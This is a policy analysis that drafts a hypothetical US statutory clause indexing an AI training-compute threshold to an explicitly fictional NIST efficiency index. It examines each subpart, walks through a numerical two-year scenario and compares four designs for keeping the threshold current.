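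The clause below would lower a US threshold as algorithms improve. It relies on a Training Efficiency Index published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. No such index exists. A value of 200 would mean developers needed half as much compute as in the base year to reach the same performance.

> (a) This Act applies to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counted by the method in the Schedule.
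>
> (b) From 2029, the threshold for each calendar year is 10²⁶ × 100 ÷ the Training Efficiency Index, which NIST or its successor publishes.
>
> (c) The index for a year is the average for the twelve months ending the previous June 30. The average for the twelve months ending June 30, 2027 equals 100.
>
> (d) The Department of Commerce uses the values available on October 1. Later revisions do not change that year's threshold. If NIST changes its method, it publishes both versions for one year, and later thresholds follow the new version's growth from that year.
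>
> (e) The Department rounds the threshold to two significant figures.
>
> (f) Each year's threshold must be between one third of and three times the previous year's.
>
> (g) If NIST publishes no index by October 1, the Department multiplies the last index used by the square root of its last published yearly ratio. After two such years in a row, the threshold stays the same until Congress acts.
>
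> (h) If a developer registers a training run and begins it before a new threshold takes effect, the old threshold applies to that run for up to twelve months.
>
> (i) The Department publishes each threshold by October 15, and it takes effect on January 1. A threshold that has not been published is not binding.
>
> (j) Every two years, a panel independent of NIST and the developers reports on whether training compute and the index still track risk. The Department must publish a reply within 90 days.

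### What each part prevents

The base amount in (a) may matter more than the index, as it did for mergers. The clause also needs a counting method, like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule. Heim and Koessler would have counted only the main phase of training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the compute used. Developers now use far more compute outside the main phase, so a law that counted only that phase would miss much of the training. Even with a good definition, the threshold depends on developers reporting their compute honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the jurisdictions it examines has an independent technical way to check those reports.

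Part (b) names a publisher and its successor, as the Clayton Act does for GNP. The publisher is NIST because a new administration could rename a smaller institute, as happened to the AI Safety Institute. NIST could start from Epoch AI's method for estimating efficiency. Heim and Koessler thought a good measure of this kind might become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, but in 2024 they advised against using one in regulation because regulators had no standard method and too little access to models.

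A legislature that accepts Heim and Koessler's argument about the fastest rate could lower the threshold by less than the full efficiency gain. If the index reached 250, the specimen would lower the threshold to 4.0 × 10²⁵ operations. Dividing the threshold by the square root of the gain instead would lower it only to 6.3 × 10²⁵.

The yearly average in (c) follows the tax code and stops one unusual model from setting the threshold. Using calendar time also avoids a problem described in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). That paper considers a warning threshold that a company would cross if its models improved at five times a baseline rate, but only if its latest two models were at least three months apart. A company that released a model every two months could never cross it, however fast its models improved. The paper proposes comparing the latest model with one at least three months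 older.

Averaging causes large errors when the measured quantity changes quickly. The 2029 threshold uses data centered on the end of 2027. If efficiency grew 2.5 times a year, the threshold would be 2.5 times too high on January 1, 2029 and about six times too high by December. A similar lag costs taxpayers only a few percent. Drafters could set a lower base amount to offset a steady lag, or adjust the threshold every three months, as in Kumar and Manning's rule.

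Part (d) prevents a later revision from changing duties that developers have already met. Its rule for joining two methods follows the 2017 tax law. AI measures may often need to be joined this way. For example, Epoch AI has described progress as about 0.6 units a year on one scale, while its published index uses another scale, on which leading models score around 150.

The rounding in (e) should match the accuracy of the measurement. SB 1047 would have rounded its $100 million figure to the nearest $100, although *SB 1047 Is Weakened* cites rough cost estimates of $70 million and $110 million for the same 10²⁶ operations, depending on the chips. Two significant figures are enough for a training total that developers may count in different ways.

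The yearly limit in (f) gives developers a worst case to plan for. Medicare's payment formula and the judges' pay formula both had limits, but Medicare's also let the gap between the target and actual spending grow. The best-known efficiency estimate, a halving every eight months, would reduce the threshold to 35 percent of its previous level each year, just above the limit of one third. If the limit were one half, the threshold would hit it every year under that estimate, and the index would become a fixed schedule. If efficiency doubled every five months, even the specimen's limit would leave the threshold more than five times too high after three years.

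Without the fallback in (g), the Department might have to freeze the threshold, as OMB froze civil fines. The Treasury's formula for its bonds assumes that recent growth continues, which is risky for AI. For example, the index might have grown by a factor of 2.5 in the last year measured, and its growth in the missing year could be anywhere from none to another factor of 2.5. Freezing the threshold or repeating the full increase could then make it wrong by a factor of 2.5. Multiplying it by the square root of 2.5, about 1.58, would make it wrong by at most that factor in either direction.

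Part (h) is based on the merger rule that protects buyers partway through a purchase. Without part (h), a developer could begin a lawful training run in November and face new duties in January. Registration and the twelve-month limit stop companies from claiming that every later model began under the old threshold. Drafters would also have to decide when further training creates a new model. Under SB 1047, fine-tuning did so if it used more than 25 percent of the original compute.

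The publication rule in (i) follows the merger statute but gives about eleven weeks' notice instead of one month, because large training runs take months. A run planned in the summer could still be subject to a lower threshold in January.

Part (j) responds to the problem with MTOPS, the old unit for computer export limits, which became a poor measure even as officials kept raising the limit. Recent evidence on perplexity shows a similar drift. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models at the same perplexity still gained capability about half as fast as the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. If it does, a fixed perplexity limit would allow steadily more capable models. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes more generally that a metric may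 stop working within a year, so even a two-year review could be too slow.

### Two years under the clause

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations in 2028. By October 1, NIST has calculated an index of 250 with its original method, which means efficiency has doubled about every nine months. It has also developed a method that puts more weight on reinforcement learning, which produces an index of 400, or a doubling every six months. Both rates are within the range of published estimates.

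The following October, NIST publishes nothing because developers have stopped sharing the data it needs.

| | Threshold for 2029 | Threshold for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Published index | 250 by the old method, 400 by the new | None |
| Rule that applies | The old method, for the year when both appear | The square root of 2.5 |
| Result under the clause | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Result under other rules | 3.3 × 10²⁵ if the new method applied at once, or 2.5 × 10²⁵ without the yearly limit | 4.0 × 10²⁵ with a freeze, or 1.6 × 10²⁵ if the last year's growth repeated |

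A developer that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 2029 has no duties under the Act. If it registers and begins an identical run in November 2029, it still has none when the run ends in March 2030. If it waits until January 2030 to begin the run, the Act applies.

Publication resumes in October 2030, when the new method gives 1,600. That is four times its value in the year when NIST published both versions, so the linked index is 250 × 4, or 1,000. This sets the 2031 threshold at 1.0 × 10²⁵, a fall from 2.5 × 10²⁵ that the yearly limit allows. If the threshold had stayed at 4.0 × 10²⁵ in 2030, the limit would have held the 2031 threshold at 1.3 × 10²⁵, and developers would still have faced a larger drop.

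Linking the methods can also preserve an error. If the new method was right, the threshold should be about 6.3 × 10²⁴, but the clause keeps it at 1.6 times that level until Congress changes the base amount. Drafters have to choose between a sudden correction, which the yearly limit would soften, and a lasting error.

### Four ways to keep the number current

The specimen is the most automatic of four plausible designs.

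| Design | Delay | Discretion | Where companies would apply pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full indexing to a technical estimate | One to two years behind the technology | Mostly with the publisher | The method and the data behind it |
| Indexing only dollar amounts to the CPI | Short, but the index ignores AI progress | Little for officials; developers estimate their own costs | The cost estimates |
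| An index proposes, an official confirms | Slightly longer than full indexing | Limited, if the official must give reasons | The official, at each adjustment |
| Periodic review without an index | As long as officials take | Wide | Every review, including the decision to do nothing |

Price indexing is the easiest method to administer and the hardest to manipulate. It keeps small companies exempt, but an AI threshold needs to stay at a constant level of capability, and price indexing doesn't ensure that.

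Officials who review a threshold periodically can use evidence that no formula includes. Heim and Koessler thought officials should check the US threshold at least every couple of months. The European Commission's slowness suggests that checking so often would be hard.

Confirmation by an official suits a disputed estimate better than full indexing does. In the example above, the official could have rejected a sudden move to the new method and explained why. Confirmation would also be easier to defend in court, as the phone-bill case suggests. But the law has to specify what happens if the official does nothing. If the change cannot take effect without the official's approval, the design becomes another periodic review. Automatic confirmation after, say, 60 days would prevent a busy or reluctant official from blocking the change through inaction. The law should also limit repeated refusals,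 or the official could postpone every unpopular adjustment, as Congress did with Medicare.

### Does an index only move the policy choice?

An opponent of the specimen could argue that NIST's staff, not Congress, would in effect set the threshold. The staff would choose the tests, decide how much weight to give programming or biology, and estimate what older methods could have achieved. In 2029, the old method exempts a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, while the new one would cover it if there were no yearly limit. Price statisticians also make choices, but their choices matter much less. The published efficiency estimates differ so much that choosing among them would largely determine which models are covered.

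The choice of baseline can also loosen a law unintentionally. A commenter on *SB 1047 Is Weakened* who tests models for dangerous abilities wrote that testers usually ask how much a model would help a criminal compared with a web search. The commenter explained that if the baseline also included every model already considered safe, each new release would raise the bar for calling the next one dangerous.

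But every other design involves the same kind of choice. If efficiency grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would, after three years, exempt models as capable as those that initially needed almost 1.6 × 10²⁷. Congress would have chosen to exempt them by leaving the threshold unchanged. An official with discretion over the threshold would also have to decide which evidence counts and whether small developers deserve relief, and might never publish the method.

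This reply shows that somebody has to choose, but not that NIST should. Voters can remove legislators who set a bad threshold, but removing statisticians for an unwelcome number would damage the index. Congress should therefore decide as much as it can in the statute, including which way the threshold moves, how much of each efficiency gain to pass on and which abilities the tests must cover. It could also let a developer show that a model above the threshold is not dangerous, as the EU AI Act does. If the index were too strict, that developer would then have to do some paperwork and testing, but an index that was too lenient would still leave dangerous models outside the law.
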